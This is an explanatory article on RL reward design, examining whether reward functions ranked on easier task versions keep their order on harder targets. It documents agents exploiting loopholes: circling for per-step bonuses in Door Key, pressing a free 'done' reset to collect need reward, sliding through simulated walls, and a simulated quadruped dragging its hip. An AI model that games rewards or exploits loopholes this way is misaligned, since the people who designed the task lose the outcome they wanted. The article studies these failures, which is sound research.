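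The designer can avoid this by turning the distance into a potential, so that the detour brings no net loss, apart from the effect of discounting. The resulting reward is valid but still hard to learn from, because the detour's first m − 1 steps each bring a loss. Until the learner finds the goal, backing out only lowers its reward, and the deeper the dead end, the less likely the learner is to get all the way out by chance.

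Researchers in evolutionary computation measured how much harm a distance score can do, using simulated robots in two walled mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and a crude compass that pointed to the goal. To evolve the networks, the researchers let each robot run for a fixed time and scored it, then copied the networks with the best scores and made small random changes to the copies. They repeated this for up to 250,000 trials. A run counted as a success if some robot ended within five units of the goal.

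The experiment used three scores. The distance score was higher the closer a robot finished to the goal. The novelty score was higher the further a robot finished from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of the goal. The third score was a random number. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, but those in the hard maze were more misleading.

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
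|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

The distance score helped in the medium maze, where it succeeded in every run while the random score succeeded in about half. In the hard maze it did no better than the random score. Distance and novelty had the same success rate in the medium maze, so a designer comparing only success rates could have chosen either. A designer who chose distance would have failed in 37 of 40 runs in the hard maze.

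The distance score was already slower on the medium maze, though. The search needed 56,334 trials on average to find a solution with it, compared with 18,274 with the novelty score, so a designer who looked at speed as well as success would have picked novelty.

The last column shows that novelty is not always a safe choice of reward. Removing two outer walls cut its success rate from 39 of 40 runs to 5 of 100, even though the change seems to simplify the maze. Without those walls, robots could leave the maze and finish in endless new places in the empty space outside, so they could earn high novelty scores without learning anything about the maze.

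The counts show that a distance score can look perfect in one maze and be worthless in another, but we can't use them to predict how often a reinforcement-learning agent would succeed with a distance reward. These scores guided evolution. Each robot received one score at the end of its run, and the score was used only to choose which networks to copy. A reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward after each action and also tries random actions, so it might escape from dead ends that trapped the robots, or get stuck in others.

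### Bonuses that add up over an episode

Episode length can change as well as the layout. As with the bicycle, the total from a bonus that the agent can collect at every step keeps growing as long as the episode lasts, while the reward for reaching the goal comes only once. Wang and colleagues call it reward flooding when such bonuses outweigh the reward for the task. Their example is the reward function for the 8×8 Door Key grid whose bonus of 0.02 per forward step led the agent to walk in circles. They point out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, although it can still change which route the agent prefers.

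In Door Key, the time limit grows with the grid. According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the limit is 640 steps on the 8×8 grid, and an agent that takes a direct 18-step path earns a reward of 0.9747. The limit is ten times the square of the grid's side, which gives 250 steps for the 5×5 grid.

A bonus of 0.002 per forward step, a tenth of the one that Wang and colleagues describe, would be harmless on the 5×5 grid but harmful on the 8×8 grid. On the 5×5 grid, an agent that wanders until time runs out and collects the bonus at every step gets 250 × 0.002 = 0.5. An agent that finishes in 10 steps does better, with 0.964 for reaching the goal and up to 0.02 in bonuses. On the 8×8 grid, the wandering agent gets 640 × 0.002 = 1.28, which is more than the roughly 1.01 that an agent gets by taking the 18-step path to the goal.

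The longer limit does damage in two ways, because it also weakens the penalty for being slow. If the agent reaches the goal at step t under a limit of T steps, it earns

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T} + 0.002\,t = 1 + t\left(0.002 - \frac{0.9}{T}\right)$$

On both grids, the agent gains 0.002 in reward for each step it delays. It also loses 0.0036 per step on the 5×5 grid, so it should finish quickly, but only 0.0014 on the 8×8 grid, so there it should delay. The gain and loss are equal when the step limit is 450.

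In principle, the agent would do best on the 8×8 grid by wandering for 639 steps and walking onto the green square on the last one, which would earn 1.38 and count as a success. But according to the Farama Foundation page, the agent in Door Key receives only its view, its direction and a line of text stating the mission, so it doesn't know how many steps have passed. An agent that reacts only to what it currently sees can't tell step 20 from step 639, so it has to choose between finishing and wandering.

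All of this assumes that a reward counts the same whenever it comes. With a discount factor below 1, bonuses late in the episode hardly matter, and most of the difference between the grids disappears:

| Discount factor | 5×5, finishing | 5×5, wandering | 8×8, finishing | 8×8, wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
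| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.002 per step is worth at most 0.002 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 in total, however long the episode is. An agent next to the goal can either take the reward for stepping onto it or keep collecting bonuses. When the episode limit is long, finishing is better as long as the bonus is below about 0.01 per step.

Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so their bonus of 0.02 is too large on both grids. Wandering is worth about 2.0 and finishing about 1.15 on the 8×8 grid, compared with 1.84 and 1.07 on the 5×5 grid. The reward was already invalid on the 5×5 grid, so the long episodes on the 8×8 grid don't explain the failure. A trial on the 5×5 grid could have exposed the problem, unless the agent learned to walk to the nearby goal before it learned that circling earns more reward.

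Episode length still matters if the easier version has very short episodes. If the designer cuts the limit on the 5×5 grid to 50 steps to save time, finishing in 10 steps is worth 0.94 and wandering is worth 0.79, so even the bonus of 0.02 is valid there.

The reward can also fail if the target task needs a higher discount factor. On long tasks a designer has good reason to raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so that a goal 200 steps ahead keeps 0.82 of its value instead of 0.13. But this also raises the maximum total value of a 0.002 bonus per step from 0.2 to 2. On the 8×8 grid, finishing is then worth only slightly more than wandering, 0.99 against 0.95. On the 16×16 grid, where the same rule would set a limit of 2,560 steps, wandering is worth about 1.85, while finishing in 40 steps is worth about 1.03.

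## What happens when the easier version leaves out a hazard or a loophole?

An easier version of a task may leave out a hazard or loophole rather than being smaller or shorter. Comparing reward functions on that version can penalise only the failures that can happen in it.

Suppose a designer has two candidate reward functions for MiniGrid's lava room, identical except that one subtracts a point for touching lava. The easier version has a plain floor without lava, so no agent ever loses that point. Both candidates give the same reward for every step, and any difference between their scores is luck. The result can be even worse when a safety term does affect rewards on the plain floor. If one candidate rewards slow, careful steps and the task metric measures speed, its agent will score lower, and the designer will discard the reward function needed for the lava room.

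The easier version can also contain a loophole that the target task lacks. For instance, many simulators let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and an agent can get a high score in simulation by learning to slide.

### A reward made of needs

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a preprint by Chase Metoyer, tests what happens when an exploit is missing during selection but present afterwards. The candidate reward functions are modelled on needs such as hunger. Each of the agent's four needs falls in response to a different event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box.

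Each need is a number from 0 to 1. It starts every episode at 0.5, rises by a fixed refill rate at each step (which can be zero) and falls by a fixed amount, its relief, when its event happens. If $h_k$ is the level of need k and $w_k$ is its weight, the total drive is

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

and the reward for a step is the fall in the drive, $V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$. The agent receives this on top of the task reward.

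Each need has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, which gives twelve numbers to search over. Random search and the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES each tried 120 settings. CMA-ES ran for twelve rounds. In each round it drew ten settings from a probability distribution, then moved and reshaped the distribution towards the ones that did best. For every setting, Metoyer trained three agents on the 8×8 Door Key grid and three on UnlockPickup. The score was the success rate averaged over all of training (the area under the learning curve), so agents that learned early scored higher.

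Three runs per task give a noisy score, so Metoyer took the top three settings from each search, trained ten new agents per task with them, and kept the best of the three. This brought the total to 1,560 training runs. Metoyer had published the protocol and the planned statistical tests before the search began.

CMA-ES produced the reward in the table below. The last column is the weight times 0.5², the reward the agent earns when an event first happens and the need is still at its starting level.

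| Event | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Reward the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

Three of the needs never refill, so only the first pickup, drop and toggle in an episode earn reward. This suits Door Key, which has one key and one door. In the final evaluation, all 20 agents with this reward learned the 8×8 grid, compared with 8 of 20 that had only the task reward. The reward also helped on a task outside the search.

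### A free reset

MiniGrid has an action called "done" that does nothing in Door Key. For the target task, Metoyer kept the same grid but added one loophole by making "done" a free reset that sets all four needs to zero. Metoyer then trained new agents from scratch on this task with the same reward.

The reset pays because the reward is the fall in the drive. At the start of an episode the drive is

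$$0.5^2 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64$$

and after a reset it is zero, so an agent that presses the button on its first step earns 0.64 at once. To earn as much in the ordinary way, it would have to see something new, pick something up, drop something and toggle something. No agent can earn more than 0.64 from its needs in one episode, because gains and losses cancel much as they do with a potential, and the drive can't fall below zero.

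Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse, since the payment for a reset at the start was positive. The results were:

| | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learning-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean reward from needs per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent on the "done" action, end of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

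With the reset, the agents earned almost all the reward that their needs could provide, but most of them failed the task. Agents with only the task reward had a mean area of 0.286 on the same grid, so the searched reward had become worse than no shaping. Without the reset it had been far better, at 0.837 in the final evaluation. The order of the two rewards therefore reversed. (An agent with only the task reward gains nothing from emptying its needs, so the reset shouldn't affect its score.)

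Reaching the goal was still the best thing to do. An agent that never gets there earns at most 0.64, while one that presses once and then takes 18 steps to the goal earns about 0.64 + 0.82 = 1.46 at γ = 0.99. So the reward was still valid, but the reset made it harder to learn from. A likely reason, which Metoyer didn't test, is that after a reset the milestones of picking up the key and opening the door earn nothing for the rest of the episode. A new agent picks among seven actions more or less at random, so its chance of avoiding a reset is (6/7)¹⁰, or 21%, over the first ten steps and 5% over the first twenty.

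This would leave the agent with little more than the task reward to learn from, which explains a fall to 0.286 but not to 0.136. Part of the gap may be chance, because the two figures come from runs with different random seeds and the areas for the task reward alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.333. Constant pressing doesn't explain the fall to 0.136 either, because by the end of training the agents pressed the button on fewer than the 14.3% of steps expected from random choices, and their behaviour was still fairly random.

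The search had no way to avoid the problem. The winner of the random search has smaller weights, one of them negative, so a reset at the start would give a reward of only 0.175. This difference wasn't visible in the scores without the reset, where the two winners did about equally well on Door Key (0.837 and 0.867). We don't know whether the random-search winner would have done better with the reset, because Metoyer retrained only the CMA-ES winner. The test also covers just one task and one learning algorithm, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

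An earlier experiment supports the result. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used a hand-designed reward with three needs and added the same kind of reset. On the 8×8 Door Key grid, 2 of 80 agents solved the task with the reset and 71 of 80 without it, this time on the same seeds. None of 20 agents solved a second task with the reset, and all 20 solved it without the reset.

Metoyer also checked 200 layouts of each task and found that in every one, some route to the goal earned more than any behaviour that never reached it. In value iteration on a small grid, the best behaviour was likewise to go to the goal, after pressing once or twice. This reward would therefore have passed the validity test of Booth and colleagues even with the loophole in place, and the failure appeared only when an agent had to learn.

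All 20 agents solved Door Key when using the loophole carried a penalty of 0.1 per press, but only 3 did when the penalty was 0.01. Leaving a loophole out of the easier version may be harmless if the target task penalizes its use heavily enough.

### Rewards that work only in a simulator

In robotics, the easier version is often a simulator and the target is a real robot. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka almost entirely in simulation, and thought its strong results there were a promising sign for real robots. A year later, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tried such rewards on a real four-legged robot that had to walk forward at 2 metres per second.

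They ran the search once with only that instruction and again with safety instructions to hold the torso steady at 0.34 metres above the ground, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints within their limits. They trained agents on the two resulting rewards in simulation, then tested the agents on the robot.

| Reward | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
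| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

The ranking of the rewards reversed between simulation and the real robot. With the reward that did best in simulation, the robot learned to drag three feet and its hip along the ground. This gait worked in the simulator, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The task metric in the simulator depended only on speed, so it couldn't register the problem. Each step scored

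$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-2)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where v is the forward speed. This gives about 0.89 at 1.83 m/s and 0.70 at 1.70 m/s, a clear win for the dragging gait. The safer reward multiplies terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so bad posture reduces what the robot earns for speed. If the torso is 10 centimetres too low, for example, the height term alone cuts the reward to 61%. Ma and colleagues note that a robot can often raise its simulated score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that goes by this score therefore tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

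The agents never trained on the real robot, so this case differs somewhat from training a new agent on the target. A robot that practised on real ground, where dragging its hip doesn't work, might have learned a better gait from the same reward. Metoyer's agents did train with the loophole present, so that experiment tests ranking transfer more directly, although it used a toy world.

### Lifting the feet

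A robot can walk on a flat floor with its feet barely off the ground, but it will trip if it walks that way on rough ground. Rewards for rough ground therefore often include a term for foot clearance. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), the robot earns reward for lifting each swinging foot above the highest ground around it. The reward in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises a moving foot by its squared distance from a target height, so that the robot lifts its feet even when it trains on a flat surface.

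If a designer compared rewards on a flat floor, a reward without the Solo12 penalty could easily rank higher, because the penalty would make the robot spend effort on something that has no benefit there. Other terms would have no effect. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) uses two terms for stepping over hazards that are zero unless a swinging foot is above a hazard. On a floor without hazards, a reward with these terms is identical to one without them, so comparing the two there cannot show which is better.

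*GRAFT* (2026) adds reward terms for foot clearance and foot placement when it adapts an existing walking controller to rough terrain. Another term suppresses the adaptation on flat ground, so the useful behaviour evidently differs between the two surfaces. Robots trained with a reward designed for flat ground can still handle some roughness. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), two-legged robots coped with height differences of about 1 centimetre, and a robot called Daisy4 coped with 4 centimetres before it got stuck.

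This evidence about walking is indirect. It shows that engineers add clearance terms for rough ground, but not how often they would have rejected those terms after comparing reward functions on flat ground.

### Sliding along simulated walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well a simulator's ranking of policies (not reward functions) holds on a real robot. They tested nine navigation agents that differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a room, scanned the room into the simulator and sent each agent along the same routes in both, making 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones in total.

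The first test used the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition. Nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, so simulated success rates could hardly distinguish between agents whose success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

The trouble arose partly because agents in the simulator slid along a wall when they hit it. The simulator also measured the distance covered in a slide as a straight line between its two ends, which could pass through the wall. Agents learned to use these slides as shortcuts, which failed badly on the real robot because its bump sensors make it stop on contact.

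Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with different amounts of noise in the robot's movements. The rankings agreed best with sliding off and no noise. The next table compares those settings with the ones used in the competition. Path efficiency combines success with how direct the route was. Kendall's tau is calculated from the number of pairs in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

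| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by path efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Kendall's tau, by path efficiency | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The agent with the best path efficiency on the real robot also came first in the simulator, by 0.81 to 0.80 with sliding on and by 0.70 to 0.64 with sliding off. Choosing the top agent would therefore have been correct even with the flawed simulator, but the margin was too small to rely on.

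### Can correcting the simulator solve the problem?

The navigation results suggest that when an easier version ranks candidates badly because something is missing or wrong, as in these examples, the designer can fix that version. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger improvement. Across four robot tasks, scores on a standard simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with real results, so systems with higher simulated scores tended to do worse on real robots. With simulations built to match the real conditions, the correlation was 0.895.

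Recent results are mostly encouraging too. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies in a simulator that is a neural network, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard from real robots. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success for four kinds of policy on three tasks. A smaller check in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) covered three policies on one task, and the same two succeeded in simulation and in reality.

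*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and ranked them correctly in simulation in eight. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, but the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulator greatly overestimated the second policy, but choosing that policy would have lowered the real success rate by only five percentage points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that weights each wrong ordering by the gap in real performance between the two policies.

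These studies all rank finished policies, so their good results may not carry over to selecting rewards. Such policies usually learn from recorded demonstrations and have had little chance to discover a particular simulator's flaws. In a reward search, each agent practises in the simulator for a long time and the search keeps whichever reward led to the highest score, so an exploitable flaw is much more likely to affect the result. Kadian and colleagues' agents, which found the sliding trick, had learned by reinforcement in the simulator.

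Another possible correction is to randomise the simulator, varying friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that an agent can't depend on one exact set of values. In the DrEureka experiments, this raised the real robot's average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s without changing the reward. But when a language model chose the ranges without knowing which values the robot could handle, 15 of 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way.

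That result concerns training, however. Ma and colleagues couldn't rank their 16 policies by simulated score because each had trained under different variations, so they tested all 16 on the real robot. To rank rewards with randomised simulations, a designer would have to test every agent under the same variations. Varying friction and mass also wouldn't reveal a missing action such as Metoyer's reset.

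A designer needs results from the target to measure whether a correction has worked. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of robot runs to calculate their correlations. They used the same nine agents to choose the best simulator settings and to calculate the correlations, so the figures after the correction are probably somewhat inflated. More importantly, their agents sometimes succeeded on the real robot, whereas a designer whose candidates all score zero on the target has no correlation to calculate. That designer can still watch the agents and remove tricks that clearly wouldn't work on the target, but can't use this method to check whether the remaining ranking is right.

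## Do rankings carry over when the same rewards are tested on both versions?

The most direct way to test whether rankings carry over is to train agents with the same rewards on an easy task and a hard one, then compare the two rankings. Hardly anyone seems to have set out to run this test. But several papers report scores for a few rewards on several tasks, usually to compare methods, and those scores allow a rough comparison.

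### Five rewards on two grids

Wang and colleagues trained agents on both the 5×5 and the 8×8 Door Key grid. The table shows the agents' success rates for five rewards. RND, or random network distillation, is a bonus for unfamiliar views. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each view into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the prediction error times a coefficient, so it shrinks as a view becomes familiar.

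| Reward | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| RND, coefficient 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| Hand-written | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| No shaping | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| RND, coefficient 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| RND, coefficient 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Each figure covers a thousand episodes, so the top three rewards on the small grid are one success apart. On the larger grid, agents with one of these rewards always succeed, while agents with the other two almost never do. A designer who chose the reward with the highest score on the small grid would have got a 0.9% success rate on the larger one, where another of the three gave 100%.

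To calculate Kendall's tau for two such rankings, take every pair of rewards and check whether the same one is ahead in both. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs swap and there are n rewards, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The five rewards form ten pairs, three of which change order between the two versions. RND at 0.01 falls behind both the hand-written reward and no shaping, and RND at 0.1 falls behind RND at 0.5. The other seven pairs keep their order, so τ is (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Without ties, a randomly chosen pair keeps its order with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is 70% here.

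Tau gives every swap the same weight. The swap at the bottom of the table involves only four successes in a thousand episodes, too few to matter, while the swap between RND at 0.01 and the hand-written reward means a loss of 99 percentage points in success rate.

A variant called tau-b allows for ties. With P pairs in total, of which $T_E$ are tied on the easier version and $T_H$ on the target, it is

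$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_E)(P - T_H)}}$$

Suppose the designer treats the top three rewards on the small grid as tied, which is sensible. Three pairs drop out, six of the other seven keep their order, and tau-b is 5 ÷ √(7 × 10) = 0.60. The agreement looks better than before, but the small grid no longer helps the designer choose among the top three, which is the only choice that matters.

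Wang and colleagues describe the hand-written reward only as a human design with tuned bonuses and don't say whether it was the same on both grids. The other four rewards are the same on both, but they all fail on the 8×8 grid, so comparing only those four can't reveal a serious mistake.

The table leaves out the language model's rewards because the model wrote a new one for each grid and each run, so their averages compare ways of getting a reward, not individual rewards. The order of these averages still reversed between grids. Rewards that the model wrote in one attempt reached 85.3% on the 5×5 grid, below the 99.8% without shaping, but 58.3% on the 8×8 grid, far above the 2.3% without shaping. Agents almost always solved the small grid without shaping, so good rewards could barely help there, while bad ones could still do harm. A designer who used that grid to decide whether to use a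 language model would have decided against it.

Some comparisons did hold up. Hand-written rewards were ahead of no shaping both on UnlockPickup and, by less than a percentage point, on BlockedUnlockPickup, its harder form with the ball. The RND bonus with a coefficient of 0.1, which stayed the same everywhere, did worse than no shaping on seven of the nine MiniGrid tasks and tied with it at zero on the other two. (It didn't do worse everywhere. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it had the higher average return, 549 compared with 453.)

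### Three tasks with keys and doors

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* has cleaner data, with 20 agents for each reward on each of three tasks. Metoyer tested the winners of the CMA-ES search and the random search, a bonus for views that are new within an episode, the task reward alone, and the hand-designed "satiation" reward from the earlier paper. The search did not use the third task, KeyCorridor, in which the agent has to open the door of a side room, take the key and then open a locked door in front of the target.

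The table gives the average area under the learning curve, with the number of agents that solved the task in brackets. The area can still distinguish between rewards when every agent eventually solves the task.

| Reward | DoorKey 8×8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
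| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Satiation | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20), with hand-wired events |

DoorKey is clearly the easiest of the three tasks and the only one that can serve as an easier version. The search also used UnlockPickup, but agents with only the task reward or the novelty bonus did no better there than on KeyCorridor.

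The first four rewards rank in largely the same order on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Only one of the six pairs swaps, which gives a tau of 0.67, but that pair is the top two rewards. A designer who chose by DoorKey would have taken the random-search winner and got 0.298 on KeyCorridor instead of 0.457. That is still far better than the 0.064 from the novelty bonus.

The swap is probably not just noise. Pairing each of the 20 agents trained with one reward with each of the 20 trained with the other gives 400 pairs. On DoorKey, the random-search winner's agent had the larger area in about 69% of pairs, while on KeyCorridor the CMA-ES winner's agent did in about 82%. On UnlockPickup, the CMA-ES winner's agent was ahead in 58%, which chance could easily produce. Nobody knows why the order changed on KeyCorridor, but the first pickup in an episode earns 0.16 with the CMA-ES winner and only about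 0.01 with the other reward, which may matter more when the key is in a separate room.

The satiation reward shows a more serious reversal. It came first on DoorKey, where all 20 of its agents solved the task, but only 1 of 20 solved UnlockPickup, compared with 8 for the CMA-ES winner. It responds to any pickup and any change to a door on both tasks, so the reward is the same on the easy task and the hard one. Metoyer included it only for reference and planned no statistical test for it.

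The satiation reward's first place on KeyCorridor isn't evidence that the earlier ranking returned, because Metoyer wired it by hand there to respond only to picking up a key and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests that the number of doors explains its lead. The CMA-ES winner rewards opening a door only once per episode, and the agent may collect that reward at the side room before it reaches the locked door. The satiation reward's need for an open door instead keeps refilling until the locked door opens. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and the saved records don't include door events. It also can't explain the gap between the two search winners, because the random-search winner rewards door opening only once as well.

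Metoyer's six finalists provide one more comparison, since each has separate scores on DoorKey and UnlockPickup from the second round of training.

| Finalist | DoorKey 8×8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, no. 116 | 0.911 | 0.340 |
| Random search, no. 57 (winner) | 0.875 | 0.389 |
| Random search, no. 103 | 0.870 | 0.368 |
| CMA-ES, no. 92 | 0.839 | 0.336 |
| CMA-ES, no. 113 (winner) | 0.818 | 0.373 |
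| CMA-ES, no. 94 | 0.766 | 0.227 |

Ten of the fifteen pairs of finalists keep their order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. The finalist that came last on DoorKey also came last on UnlockPickup. The best finalist on DoorKey scored 0.049 lower on UnlockPickup than the best finalist there, a gap about the size of the random error in these averages.

### How well does a ranking agree with itself?

Training results depend partly on chance, so a ranking can change when the designer repeats training on the same task with new random seeds. A low tau between two tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that difficulty changed the order.

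The six finalists show how large this effect can be. In the search, which trained three agents per task, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random-search finalists. In the second round, which trained ten new agents on each of the same two tasks, all three scored lower than the random-search finalists. The tau between the two rounds is −0.33. Part of the reason is that the finalists had the best of many noisy scores in the search, so some of those scores were too high. The finalists were also close in quality, and Metoyer notes that the different sets of seeds could have contributed.

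With so few rewards, tau itself is very uncertain. If two rankings of n rewards are unrelated and have no ties, tau averages zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

This standard deviation is about 0.49 for four rewards, 0.41 for five and 0.35 for six. None of the values so far is two standard deviations from zero, so they can't establish that rankings carry over in general. The individual reversals are more informative, because some are based on 20 agents per reward or on differences of 99 points.

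How much luck matters varies by task. For each task, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every pairing of five language-model rewards and five random seeds. The table gives the share of the variation in results that they attribute to the reward, with a 95% interval.

| Task | Share due to the reward | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 66–100% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0–90% |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | 19% | 0–70% |
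| Hopper | 7% | 0–63% |

On the 8×8 Door Key grid, one run per reward already gives a fairly repeatable ranking. On Hopper, if the estimate of 7% is right, the correlation between two single-run rankings of the same rewards would be only about 0.1. A designer who compared an easier hopping task with the real one in this way would find almost no agreement even if difficulty made no difference. (The intervals are very wide, so the contrast between the top and bottom rows is safer than any single figure.)

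### Changing the learner

Booth and colleagues ranked rewards using different learners on the same task, Hungry-Thirsty. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.) They also used four different algorithms to test 107 rewards that the experts in their study had written. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over all of training. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that keep their order, which is approximate if there are ties.

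| Rewards | What changed | Tau-b | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO to A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C to DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
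| 107 | PPO to DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | DDQN to Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C to Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

These figures are startling, since a coin toss would get 50% of the pairs right. They are less damning for a designer who needs only the winner, though. Suppose a small fraction p of the rewards works, and these stay ahead of all the others in both rankings, while the order within each group is pure chance. Only pairs with one reward from each group then contribute to tau, which comes out at about

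$$\tau \approx 2p(1-p)$$

If 5% of the rewards work, tau is only 0.095, even though any reward from the top of the first ranking would also do well in the second. Most rewards in a large random set may fail, and the order of the failures brings tau closer to zero but doesn't matter to the designer.

But Booth and colleagues also found that the best reward changed with every change of discount factor or learning rate. In further tests with 1,000 agents per reward, the best reward for one setting beat the top three from another in 16 of 18 comparisons. Among the algorithms, only PPO and A2C shared a best reward, which was the plain task metric.

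The same reward could work very well with one algorithm and fail with another. One that gave −0.1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of difficulty, because the grid stayed the same size within each one. The changes to the learner were also drastic, since a discount factor of 0.99 gives the agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps, compared with 5 at 0.8 and 2 at 0.5. The set of 107 contained only rewards that were valid in the easy layouts, so it left out the broken rewards that would be easiest to rank consistently. Still, designers often change the discount factor or the algorithm's settings when they move from an easier version to the target, and these results are a good reason to keep the learner fixed.

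### Exploration bonuses on Atari games

Atari games differ widely in how hard it is to find any reward, so researchers can use them to compare bonuses across levels of difficulty. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) used the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout and changed only the bonus. They tested on Montezuma's Revenge, which is famous for its rare rewards, on a standard set of seven hard-to-explore games, and on easier games.

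The recent bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the hard set. On easier games they could do worse than epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. The abstract of the later version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020), ends with a warning about "good results on a single domain".

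Exploration bonuses hurt performance on easier games, which fits the worry that an easy task makes them look bad. But this doesn't show that a designer would lose anything by rejecting them based on those games, because in the 2019 experiments they didn't help on the hard games either. The easier games are also different games from Montezuma's Revenge, not simplified versions of it as a small grid is of a large one.

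### Two thousand curiosity programs

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. They searched for short programs that calculate a curiosity bonus, each built from at most seven operations, such as a small neural network or a memory of recent states. After removing duplicates and obviously useless programs, they had about 52,000 left. They tried half of these in a grid world and scored each one by how many different cells the agent visited in 2,500 steps. Most programs did poorly, and only about 0.5% clearly stood out.

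Alet and colleagues then tested the top 2,000 programs on two harder tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft (lunar lander) and swinging up a two-part pendulum (acrobot). Agents had 37,500 steps on the first and 50,000 on the second, and saw lists of numbers instead of images. They report a good correlation between performance in the grid world and on each new task. Over 90% of the programs with a significantly good score in the grid world (more than 400 cells) also did well on both new tasks.

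Finally, they tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper, for 500,000 steps each. The table gives their intervals for the average return.

| Type of bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
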